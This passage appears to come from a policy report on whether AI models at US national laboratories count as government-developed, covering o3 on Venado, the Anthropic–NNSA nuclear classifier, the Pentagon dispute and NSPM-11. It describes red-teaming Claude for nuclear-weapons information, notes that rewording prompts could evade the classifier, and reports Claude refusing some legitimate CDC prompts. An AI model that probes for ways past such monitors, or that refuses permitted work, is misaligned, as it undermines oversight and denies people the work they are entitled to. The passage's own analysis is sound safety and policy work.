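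The fourth premise is the most doubtful. The court's tax cases count against it, since the contractors in them also worked with the government's property and money, and the court still considered them separate from the government. But the court had a special reason to be strict, because each exemption would have cost a state revenue. An AI agreement would have a different aim, so "the government" might mean something different in it.

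Ordinary usage does not settle whether a contractor's work counts as the government's. Most people would say that the US government developed the atomic bomb, although the University of California ran wartime Los Alamos under a contract. They would probably also say that Lockheed Martin developed the F-35 fighter, even though the government ordered it and paid for most of its development. A national laboratory seems closer to the first case, because the government owns the site and the contractor has no product of its own to sell. The argument that the government developed a model is therefore fairly persuasive for a secret weapons model that a laboratory trained from scratch, but less so for a company's model that the laboratory only adapted.

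Other states would not have to accept American definitions. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control, whether or not they are officials. The articles cover responsibility for breaches of international law, so they would not settle who "developed" a model. But they would probably carry more weight in a dispute between states than a case about New Mexico's taxes.

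Drafters could avoid most of this argument by exempting "the activities of a government" instead of models "developed by the government". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred states from taxing the "activities" of the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that these activities included the work of the commission's management contractors, so the contractors did not have to pay the tax. Congress repealed the provision the next year, but given that ruling, the "activities" wording would be much more likely to cover a contractor-run laboratory. Naming the contractors would be safer still.

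### Would SB 53 apply at Livermore?

Suppose LLNS used El Capitan, Livermore's supercomputer, to train a model large enough to be covered by California's SB 53. The law would apply if LLNS is a "person", a term the law does not define.

LLNS would almost certainly be a "person". It is a limited liability company, and the legislature mainly had companies in mind as developers. LLNS could object that it trained the model for NNSA, but an agency's order does not change who did the training. California could also cite the New Mexico case, where contractors with similar arrangements were separate from the government.

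The law's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and it is less clear whether LLNS would reach that figure. HigherGov lists the contract's potential value as $93.3 billion over 24 years and four months, an average of about $3.8 billion a year. Nearly all of that reimburses costs. In 1982 the Supreme Court let New Mexico treat reimbursements for salaries and internal costs as gross receipts. If the law counted reimbursements the same way, LLNS would be far above the threshold. If only its fee counted, LLNS would probably fall below the threshold, unless it had to add its affiliates' revenue.

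Federal immunity could still prevent California from enforcing these duties. SB 53 treats LLNS like any other developer, so it does not discriminate against the government as Washington's law did, but it may still violate the ban on regulating the federal government directly. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), which the court cited in the Hanford case, the court accepted that a government-owned facility doing federal work is immune from direct state regulation, even when a private company runs it, unless Congress has clearly consented. Congress had consented in *Goodyear*, which concerned compensation for an injured worker. No comparable consent is known for state rules on AI.

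Unlike a tax, which takes money from the contractor, a duty to publish safety reports on a weapons model would affect how a federal laboratory does its work, so a court would probably stop California from enforcing it against LLNS, even though LLNS is a "person". Secrecy laws would override much of the duty anyway. California would have a better case if LLNS had trained the model for a private sponsor to sell, because the work would be less clearly federal, although the government would still own the facility. If the state wrote a stricter law only for models trained under federal contracts, the Hanford decision would be a strong precedent against that law.

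This immunity would not help the United States show that the government had developed the model. It protects federal work from interference by the states, whoever does the work, and it comes from the constitutional rule that federal law prevails over state law. That rule does not limit what the federal government can agree with other countries, so LLNS could be protected from interference by California and still be subject to an international agreement.

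## OpenAI's models on the Los Alamos supercomputer

The public announcements about the OpenAI model on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, do not mention any further training. The case therefore tests whether hosting a copy of a model is enough to make it the government's.

### Earlier tests at the laboratory bench

An earlier project did not require OpenAI to hand over any weights. In July 2024, OpenAI announced that it would work with the laboratory's Bioscience Division to measure how much GPT-4o helped experts and novices with practical biology (OpenAI, 2024). The concern was that AI might give an untrained person the skills to make a biological weapon. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) reported that ChatGPT-4 had given people a "mild uplift" in earlier written tests, meaning they did somewhat better with its help, but carrying out a laboratory procedure with real samples is harder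 than describing it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each had to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, grow the bacteria and make them produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five participants could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

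Three people in the ChatGPT group finished on their first attempt, compared with one in the internet group. If ChatGPT had made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still have been in its group about 26% of the time, so this is weak evidence of uplift. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group had succeeded. The paper reports a final total of three for the internet group but describes only two successes. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

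The observations were perhaps more useful than the scores. In preliminary trials, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

The participants typed their questions to ChatGPT, so Los Alamos could test what the model could do without a copy of its weights. The laboratory had no more claim to the model than any other user.

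### The agreement and the machine

OpenAI announced the hosting agreement on 30 January 2025 at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and Trump administration representatives, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. OpenAI promised to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

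Microsoft's role in the deployment is unclear. OpenAI said that it would work with Microsoft, its preferred partner for computing infrastructure, and Axios reported that the two companies would deploy the model together. Neither OpenAI nor Axios explained what Microsoft would do on Venado, which is not a Microsoft machine. Los Alamos and NNSA did not mention Microsoft in their announcements when the model went into service.

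Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NVIDIA worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory to design and install Venado, according to the laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). Each of Venado's 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips joins a general-purpose processor to a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most of the computation when an AI model runs. The machine also has 920 superchips with only general-purpose processors. In its first year, scientists used it for unclassified research on materials, disease and the electricity grid.

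### The move to a classified network

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives and armed security brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 Vox article by a reporter who had visited the laboratory.

Los Alamos National Laboratory said in January that it would move Venado to a classified network. Vox dates the move to August, while the laboratory said on 28 August only that it happened "earlier this year". The move cut off several unclassified research projects, which is one reason for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. Vox expected them to start up in summer 2026, but in July NNSA said they would be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028.

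The laboratory and NNSA announced the launch on 28 August 2025, giving the ageing of plutonium and "effective guardrails against biological threats" as two examples of what scientists would study.

Plutonium ageing matters because the United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, and the plutonium in its weapons changes slowly as it decays. Scientists have to use simulations, laboratory experiments and the records of more than 1,000 past tests to judge whether old weapons would still work. The announcements do not explain how o3 helps, but a language model could plausibly write simulation code, search old reports or suggest experiments. Neither announcement describes the biological work, which may build on the 2024 project.

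The Vox article does not say that anyone trained o3 on the records of past tests. It does describe those records as "training data for artificial intelligence" and reports that the chatbot has access to secret nuclear data, which could suggest that Los Alamos has done more than host the model. But a model can use a document without being trained on it. If a physicist pastes a secret test report into a conversation and asks why two measurements disagree, the model processes the report and the question to produce an answer, but its weights do not change.

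Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on" the system. In a 2026 news item marking a year of the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported increased use of "super intelligence models" on Venado. The laboratory now applies the label "super intelligence" to its AI work in general, so the phrase does not imply that these models are more capable than others. The plural "models" may mean that Venado now runs something besides o3, the only model the laboratory named at the launch.

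### What Livermore has

Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share Venado, so a physicist at Livermore, in California, can ask a classified question of an OpenAI model that runs in New Mexico. Venado was the only machine OpenAI named when it described its work with the three weapons laboratories in December 2025.

Livermore also has its own routes to AI models. Westlund (2026), in *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable*, a set of slides from the laboratory's computing centre, lists three:

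1. **Commercial endpoints.** An endpoint is an address to which a program sends its questions. The model runs in a cloud service with FedRAMP High approval, the strictest level of a federal security scheme for unclassified data. The laboratory gives each user $500 a year to spend, and users may not send classified information.
2. **Open-weight models hosted by the centre.** The developers of these models have published the weights for anyone to download. The centre runs copies on its own machines, including classified ones, at no charge to users.
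3. **Models that users host themselves.** A research group chooses a model and runs it on the centre's hardware, and the centre helps it to do so safely.

None of these routes shows a separate copy of o3 or any other closed OpenAI model on a Livermore machine. One slide includes "o3" in a diagram of software tools, and another includes Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, but neither shows where the weights are. A program at Livermore could reach an OpenAI model through a commercial endpoint. OpenAI has also published some open-weight models, which Livermore could host without a special agreement.

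Sandia has had its own chat tool since May 2024. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2025), employees can use it for sensitive but unclassified questions.

The routes differ in how much power they give the laboratory over a model:

| Route | Where the weights are | Who can change them | Who can end the laboratory's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial endpoint | The provider's cloud | The provider | The provider or the laboratory |
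| OpenAI's model on Venado | A government machine | Probably the laboratory, if the contract and any technical locks allow it | The laboratory; OpenAI's rights depend on the contract |
| Open-weight model at Livermore | A government machine | The laboratory, within the licence | The laboratory; the developer cannot recall the files |

Livermore's computing centre also provides hardware and software for training models on the laboratory's own data. An open-weight model is the easiest to start from because the laboratory does not have to negotiate for the weights. If a national laboratory ever claims to have developed a model by adapting someone else's, the original may well be open-weight.

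### What changes when the weights are on a government machine

Someone using ChatGPT at home sends text to a data centre and gets text back, while OpenAI keeps the weights. OpenAI can replace the model overnight, study how people use it, or close an account. On Venado, the people who run the machine hold most of these powers, at least in practice.

Laboratory administrators who can read the disks are technically able to copy the weights, and a copy would work as well as the original. OpenAI could have encrypted the weights so that Venado could run them but its administrators could not read them, though neither party has said whether it did. The armed escort suggests that someone thought the weights were valuable enough to steal.

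*Inspection* also becomes easier for the laboratory and much harder for everyone else. If the laboratory can read the weights, its scientists could examine the model's internal workings or test it in secret. OpenAI cannot see the questions asked on a classified network unless the government lets OpenAI's cleared staff look. A foreign inspector would have to enter a weapons laboratory to examine the model.

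An inspector might be able to identify the model on Venado without going there, by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight gives a different code. If the inspector examined o3 at OpenAI and calculated its hash, and Los Alamos then reported the same hash for its own copy, the inspector would know that the two were the same. This would work only if the two files had exactly the same format and the inspector believed the laboratory's report. It would not work for an adapted model, whose hash would be different and whose weights might contain secrets.

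Updates are slower on Venado. It has no internet connection, so OpenAI cannot update the model there remotely, as it does with ChatGPT. Someone has to bring the new weights through security, and the laboratory has to agree to install them. The copy on Venado can therefore fall behind the public service, and it can keep running after OpenAI has withdrawn the same model from sale.

Running o3 on Venado most changes OpenAI's ability to withdraw it. If a laboratory uses a model through a commercial endpoint, the company can cut off access within minutes. To remove o3 from Venado, OpenAI would need the laboratory's cooperation or a legal remedy, which might be only money. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a copyright owner whose work the government uses without permission can sue for compensation but normally cannot make the government stop. The same rule covers contractors that act with the government's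 consent. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all, so OpenAI might have to rely on its contract or on trade secret law.

This would have mattered in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If Anthropic's model had been on an isolated government machine, the company could have objected to a particular use but could not have prevented it by switching the model off.

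### The terms of the agreement

OpenAI and Los Alamos have published a few terms of their agreement, which covers o-series models on one named machine shared by three laboratories. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. The announcement does not make clear whether those researchers also carry out the review, or whether OpenAI can refuse a use. If it can, the government does not have full control of the model even on its own classified machine.

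The announcements do not give the price, the length of the agreement or the terms of any licence to the weights. They do not specify whether the laboratory may copy the weights to another machine or train them further, or whether it must delete them when the agreement ends. Nor do they identify the owner of the weights, probably because both sides assumed it was OpenAI. The memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the Department of Energy in December 2025 leaves specific projects to later agreements, so it does not appear to settle these points either.

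It is unclear who OpenAI's partner is. OpenAI wrote of an agreement with "the U.S. National Laboratories", Los Alamos described a partnership between OpenAI and the laboratory, and Axios called it a deal with the government. Laboratory contractors often sign supply contracts in their own names. If Triad signed this one, a private company may hold the licence, even though the government owns the disks.

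Under the sample clause, this secrecy would prevent other states from checking an American claim to own the copy on Venado. Some terms may be secret for good reasons, such as commercial confidentiality or protecting the weights from theft. But a government relying on an ownership exemption would still have to show somebody the ownership terms.

### Whether possession makes the model the government's

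Someone could argue that o3 on Venado belongs to the government because it is stored on government disks in a guarded government building. The argument has some merit, since the government can keep the model running even if OpenAI wants it stopped, and can keep everyone else out. Courts also commonly treat possession of an ordinary object as evidence of ownership. For example, if a laboratory has a microscope on its bench and nobody else claims it, the microscope probably belongs to the laboratory.

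Unlike a microscope, a model can be held in full by several parties at once, so possession is a poor test of whose model it is. In August 2025, OpenAI was selling the public access to o3 while weapons scientists were using it on Venado. If the two copies were identical and possession determined ownership, both OpenAI and the US government would have owned the model that the public was using. If the British government had then hosted a third copy, it would have been a third owner, and none of the three could have stopped the others from using the model.

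Possessing a copy of the weights gives the government power over that copy only. Ownership normally includes the right to stop others, but OpenAI still decides what happens to all the other copies and could go on selling o3 without asking Los Alamos. The laboratory would presumably need OpenAI's permission to give the weights to a university, though only the contract could confirm this.

A more careful version of the argument is that the government owns only the copy of o3 on Venado, while OpenAI owns the model. This could be true, much as a library owns a book but not the right to print more. US copyright law recognises this distinction in 17 U.S.C. 202, under which selling an object does not by itself transfer the copyright in the work it contains.

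But the government may not own even its copy of the weights. Software companies usually license their products instead of selling them. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a federal appeals court held that an architecture firm did not own its discs of Autodesk's design software, because the licence tightly restricted how the firm could use and transfer them. The decision does not bind courts in New Mexico, and it concerned ordinary commercial software. Still, OpenAI's licence is probably restrictive too, since the company delivered its weights under armed guard.

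The government's best reply would be to cite the Department of Energy's standard clause on records, which might seem to give it the file that OpenAI delivered if weights are records. But Triad can pass on only the rights it received. If OpenAI gave Triad a licence to run o3, Triad's contract with the government cannot turn that licence into ownership, because OpenAI is not a party to that contract.

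Under the sample clause, o3 would probably not be exempt. OpenAI developed it, and nothing public suggests that the government bought the rights. The United States could argue that "models owned by the government" includes single copies, but it would still need a contract that gave it ownership of the copy. An exemption for models "operated by or on behalf of" the government would cover the copy on Venado but not the public version, which OpenAI runs for its own customers.

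The answer would probably be the same if the copy on Venado became the last one in use. Suppose OpenAI withdrew o3 from sale and archived the weights while Los Alamos kept using its copy. OpenAI could still put o3 back on sale the next day without the laboratory's permission, even though only the government would be running the model and many people would naturally call it the government's.

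## Anthropic's nuclear risk work with the NNSA

Anthropic and NNSA built an AI system together, the nuclear classifier, whereas Los Alamos received a finished model from OpenAI. The classifier is therefore a test case for whether a government that helps build a model has "developed" it. In 2026, Anthropic's government work was interrupted by a dispute with the Pentagon, largely over who controls a model once the government is using it.

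### Testing Claude in a Top Secret environment

NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its specialists *red-teamed* the model (tried to make it misbehave) to see whether it would give information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The questions, as well as the answers, had to stay in a classified environment, because an expert's choice of question can reveal what the government considers important.

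Amazon Web Services, whose cloud Anthropic uses, helped prepare Claude for the government. The pilot ran until February 2025 and later included the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October 2024, six months after the tests started, President Biden called on DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude gave any dangerous answers or whether the company changed the model as a result.

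Testing alone gives a government a weak claim to have developed a model. A public laboratory that crash-tests a car has not designed it, even if the manufacturer strengthens a door because of the results. NNSA would have a stronger claim if its experts had written examples that Anthropic used to train Claude, but neither organization has described any such work.

### Building the classifier

The two sides announced the classifier in August 2025, after about a year of red-teaming. Anthropic described the work in enough detail to separate what each side did:

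1. NNSA used what it had learned from the tests to write a list of indicators, meaning signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to give the list to Anthropic's staff.
2. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
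3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some concerning and some benign, from examples that NNSA supplied.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's feedback, and the two sides repeated the cycle.
6. Anthropic began using the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic.

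The list's classification level allowed Anthropic staff to build the classifier without security clearances. NNSA could share some indicators drawn from its secret knowledge without revealing the knowledge itself, much as a customs service that knows smugglers' routes from secret intelligence can tell a shipping company which kinds of paperwork to check without explaining why. However, the most revealing indicators may have been too sensitive for the list, in which case the classifier would miss conversations that a cleared expert would recognise.

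Anthropic, for its part, did not want to show its customers' conversations to a nuclear weapons agency. It generated artificial prompts instead, so NNSA could judge the classifier without reading anything a real user had written. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* cites a company spokesperson as saying that Anthropic did this to protect privacy.

Anthropic did not specify what kind of AI the classifier is. The company may have trained new weights, or it may have given an existing model written instructions based on NNSA's list. In the second case, the government would have contributed to the instructions, but there would be no new model to which an exemption for "AI models" could apply.

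### What the test results imply

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and labeled no benign prompts as concerning. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 prompts.

Anthropic did not report how many of the prompts were concerning, but the percentages imply an answer. If p is the share that were concerning, the classifier got 94.8% of that share right and all of the rest:

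0.948p + (1 − p) = 0.962

This gives p = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 71% to 75%. If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning and 81 benign. The classifier missed about 11 of the 219 and made no mistakes on the 81.

About 80 benign prompts are too few to show that false positives are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would still get all 80 right about 45% of the time (0.99^80). One that wrongly flagged 3.7% would do so about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, the test rules out only false-positive rates above about 3.7%.

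A rate of 3.7% would hardly have shown in the test, where it would have added three false alarms to about 208 correct ones. But Anthropic itself describes nuclear conversations as rare, and people planning a weapon are presumably a tiny part of them. Suppose that people have 100,000 conversations with Claude on nuclear subjects and that 100 of these are concerning. The classifier catches about 95 of the 100, and the number of false alarms depends on the rate that the test could not measure:

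| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real cases caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 3,696 | 95 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 999 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

The test results are consistent with every row. In the first row, a reviewer would have to read about 40 flagged conversations to find one that mattered.

The 94.8% detection rate may also be too high for real use. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the published score came from prompts used in training, the classifier would do worse on new ones. A determined person could also experiment until they found wording that escaped detection, then reuse it, so the results of their conversations would not be independent. If they were, with a 5.2% chance of escaping each time, someone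 who chatted with Claude ten times would almost certainly trigger the classifier at least once.

### False alarms and Khlaaf's criticism

The classifier produced some false positives once it was running on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. For such cases, Anthropic uses a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about how close a country is to having a bomb might look alarming alone, but it looks like ordinary curiosity beside a dozen others about that day's headlines. The second step correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

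A second step that screens out false alarms can make a mediocre classifier useful. If this step dismissed 95% of the false alarms in the table's first row and kept all the real ones, about 185 false alarms would remain alongside the 95 real cases, so about a third of the alarms would be real. Anthropic's announcement gave no such figures for actual traffic. Its main evidence that the classifier catches real attempts is that the classifier flagged some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. But they were deliberately writing concerning prompts, so this was not very different from the original test.

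Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the classifier has much to detect. She has a background in nuclear safety, and the institute is a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is irrelevant if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

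Anthropic justifies the work mainly by pointing to future risks. As models become more capable, the company wants to monitor whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. A great deal of nuclear physics is public, and a capable model might help someone find, connect and understand it, although Khlaaf is right that a model cannot repeat a secret it has never seen. The classifier could also be useful when Claude's answers are worthless, because it identifies people trying to build a weapon.

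NNSA's unpublished test results would help settle the disagreement, at least for the models it tested. Its decision to help build a safeguard after a year of testing is weak evidence that it was worried, though possibly about later models rather than the ones it had tested.

### Who developed the classifier?

Anthropic announced that it had "co-developed" the classifier with NNSA and the national laboratories. The sample clause does not address joint work. Its word "developed" could cover only models a government developed alone, or any model it helped develop. The classifier might be exempt under the second reading but not the first.

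NNSA's part in the classifier was much like that of hospital doctors who want an app that spots a rare disease. The doctors list the symptoms for a software company and check the app's results on 300 invented patients, while the company writes and runs the program. The app would be useless without the doctors, but most people would say that the company developed it. Anthropic's press announcement called the classifier "co-developed", which is a reasonable way to credit the agency, but the company was choosing a generous word rather than interpreting a treaty.

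Most of the five tests suggest that the classifier is Anthropic's rather than the government's. Anthropic operates it on its own service, where it checks customers' conversations. Anthropic also controls it, because the company decides how much traffic to check and how to respond to flagged conversations. NNSA could refuse to help with the next version, but nothing suggests that it could order Anthropic to switch off the current one.

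Funding is harder to judge because neither the government nor Anthropic has published its costs. The government paid the NNSA and laboratory staff who tested Claude, wrote the list and checked the labels, and Anthropic presumably paid its own engineers. The answer could also depend on whether a year of red-teaming counts as part of developing the classifier or as a separate project.

The announcements do not identify the classifier's owner. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with NNSA. That suggests Anthropic was free to pass on the method, but it does not settle who has rights in the classifier. The list of indicators has no copyright in the United States if NNSA's own employees wrote it, but it might if laboratory contractors' staff did. In any case, owning the list would not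 make NNSA or a contractor an owner of the classifier.

The government's best argument is the classifier's purpose. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is one of NNSA's main jobs, and a tool for detecting people who are trying to build one serves that job directly. But Anthropic also uses the classifier to enforce its own rules against misuse, which it would want to do even if NNSA didn't exist. A rule that uses the word "exclusively", as the EU's does, would therefore probably not cover the classifier.

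NNSA wrote a list that it could share, which allowed a private company to develop the classifier. If NNSA had kept the list secret, only people with clearances could have built the classifier, probably on a government network and perhaps at a national laboratory, and Anthropic might have supplied only the underlying model.

A broad reading of "developed" would also have an odd result if other companies built their own classifiers with NNSA's help. The US government would count as a developer of safety tools at half a dozen competing firms, though not of the chatbots those tools monitor. Claude existed before the classifier, works without it, and has separate weights unless the classifier is itself a version of Claude.

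### The order to stop using Claude

The dispute that interrupted this work began at the Pentagon and was unrelated to nuclear testing. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

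On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

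This order reached NNSA within days. During the DOE contract review that Salem reported, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and issued stop-work orders to the company. Those orders probably halted the classified tests of Claude, although the court did not list the affected projects.

The classifier was safer because it ran on Anthropic's systems, where an order to federal agencies could not turn it off. Anthropic may have lost NNSA's help in updating the list of indicators and checking new labels, which would matter more as people's questions changed. If NNSA had shared control of the classifier, it could have withdrawn more than its advice.

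On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the president's order and the Pentagon's designation. The injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and agencies could still make their own lawful decisions. The NNSA could therefore restart its tests, but probably did not have to.

Parts of the government were soon working with Anthropic again. The company briefed officials on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, before announcing it in April. In June a US official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many federal agencies still use Claude in some way, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.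 Anthropic's later contribution to the Genesis Mission suggests its relationship with DOE survived too, but it is unclear whether the classified nuclear tests have resumed.

### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. It won most of its claims in the California case in August. The judge held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had also denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

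Anthropic lost the other case in September, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's use of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The decision concerns the Pentagon and its contractors, so it does not stop NNSA from working with Anthropic.

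On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against the California injunction has been on hold while the Washington case proceeds.

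### How much control Anthropic kept

Both lawsuits involved how much control Anthropic kept over Claude after delivering it. The Pentagon warned in a memorandum of 2 March that the company could disable the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". If that had been true, Anthropic would have kept much of the control over models on government systems.

Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute in California, that it cannot reach a model after supplying it to the Pentagon or one of its contractors. It cannot see what users ask, and the model does not change by itself. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Even the two prohibited uses were barred only by contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms and no direct way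 of knowing whether the Pentagon had kept to them.

The Pentagon therefore had almost complete practical control over the copies it ran, but its contract limited how it could use them, and the two sides disagreed about how strict those limits were. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memorandum, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission each time it wanted an exception. The court treated this as an offer to allow exceptions. Either way, if the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic before using a model for a particular purpose, it did not have the final say over that use.

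Anthropic also kept control over what the next model would be like. This control can restrict a government even without anyone deliberately cutting off its access. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's legitimate prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the company had intended it.

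In the Washington case, the majority was concerned about Claude's design. According to Huamani, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised. This fear is consistent with the facts in the California case, because a company that cannot alter its current model can still train a future one to refuse certain tasks. But the California judge found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would do so secretly. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

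Much of the Pentagon's use involved Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic has supplied to national security users since March 2025. Because Anthropic developed these models for a government, an exemption for models "developed for" a government would cover them. An exemption for models "operated by or on behalf of" a government would cover the copies in government service. The sample clause would probably cover neither the models nor those copies, because Anthropic developed the models itself and there is no sign that it sold the rights.

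### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It replaced the Biden memorandum that had called for classified safety tests. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems, which would include NNSA. It is addressed to the Secretary of Energy, among other officials.

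NSPM-11 requires these agencies to ensure that no company has the "capability" to block, disable, weaken or substantially change an AI system their people depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. The word order makes it somewhat unclear whether approval excuses all of these acts or only changes to the system. Either way, a company that found a dangerous fault in a model at a weapons laboratory could not fix it without first getting the government's approval.

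Agencies may meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can forbid a company to cut off a model that runs in the company's own data centre, but the company could still do it. Taken literally, the requirement therefore favours hosting the model on a government machine, as on Venado, but many agencies will probably settle for a contractual clause.

Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less clear, since Anthropic's two restrictions were promises that it could not enforce technically, and so arguably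 gave it no "capability" to prevent anything.

Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". Under such an exception, NNSA could keep testing a company's models for nuclear risks even if the government had ended its other contracts with that company. This would make sense because the public can use a dangerous model whether or not the government buys it.

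In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz both connect the memorandum to the Anthropic dispute. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as a way to manage the national security agencies' dependence on AI infrastructure that they do not own and cannot replicate. He thinks the rule against disabling a system settles who controls it once it is in use, but not who decides which uses are lawful. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology.

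NSPM-11 also distinguishes between customising AI and developing it. Where a commercial product is unsuitable, agencies may use technology that a company or the agency itself has "customized", or they may "develop" their own. This wording was not written for a treaty, but it would slightly weaken any US argument that customising a company's model is the same as developing one.

### Whether control makes a model the government's

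Suppose the Pentagon signs a contract that follows NSPM-11 and also allows any lawful use. The Pentagon runs a company's model on its own machines and decides who may use it and for what. The company may not change that copy or turn it off, and can only collect its fee and sell the same model to other customers. Somebody could reasonably argue that the copy is the government's in every way that matters, because the government has the final say over everything that happens to it.

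NSPM-11 mostly gives the government defensive powers, like those of a tenant who can keep the landlord out but does not own the house. The government can stop a company from interfering with a model, but the memorandum does not give it the right to retrain the model, copy it for an ally or keep it after the contract ends. A particular contract might grant those rights, which would make the government's claim much stronger.

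Control under NSPM-11 would also be too easy to obtain to justify an exemption. The same terms are supposed to apply to every company that supplies AI to the national security agencies, probably including most of the leading American ones. If those terms were enough, a standard purchasing clause would exempt a copy of nearly every American frontier model from an international agreement, and other countries could quickly adopt the same clause.

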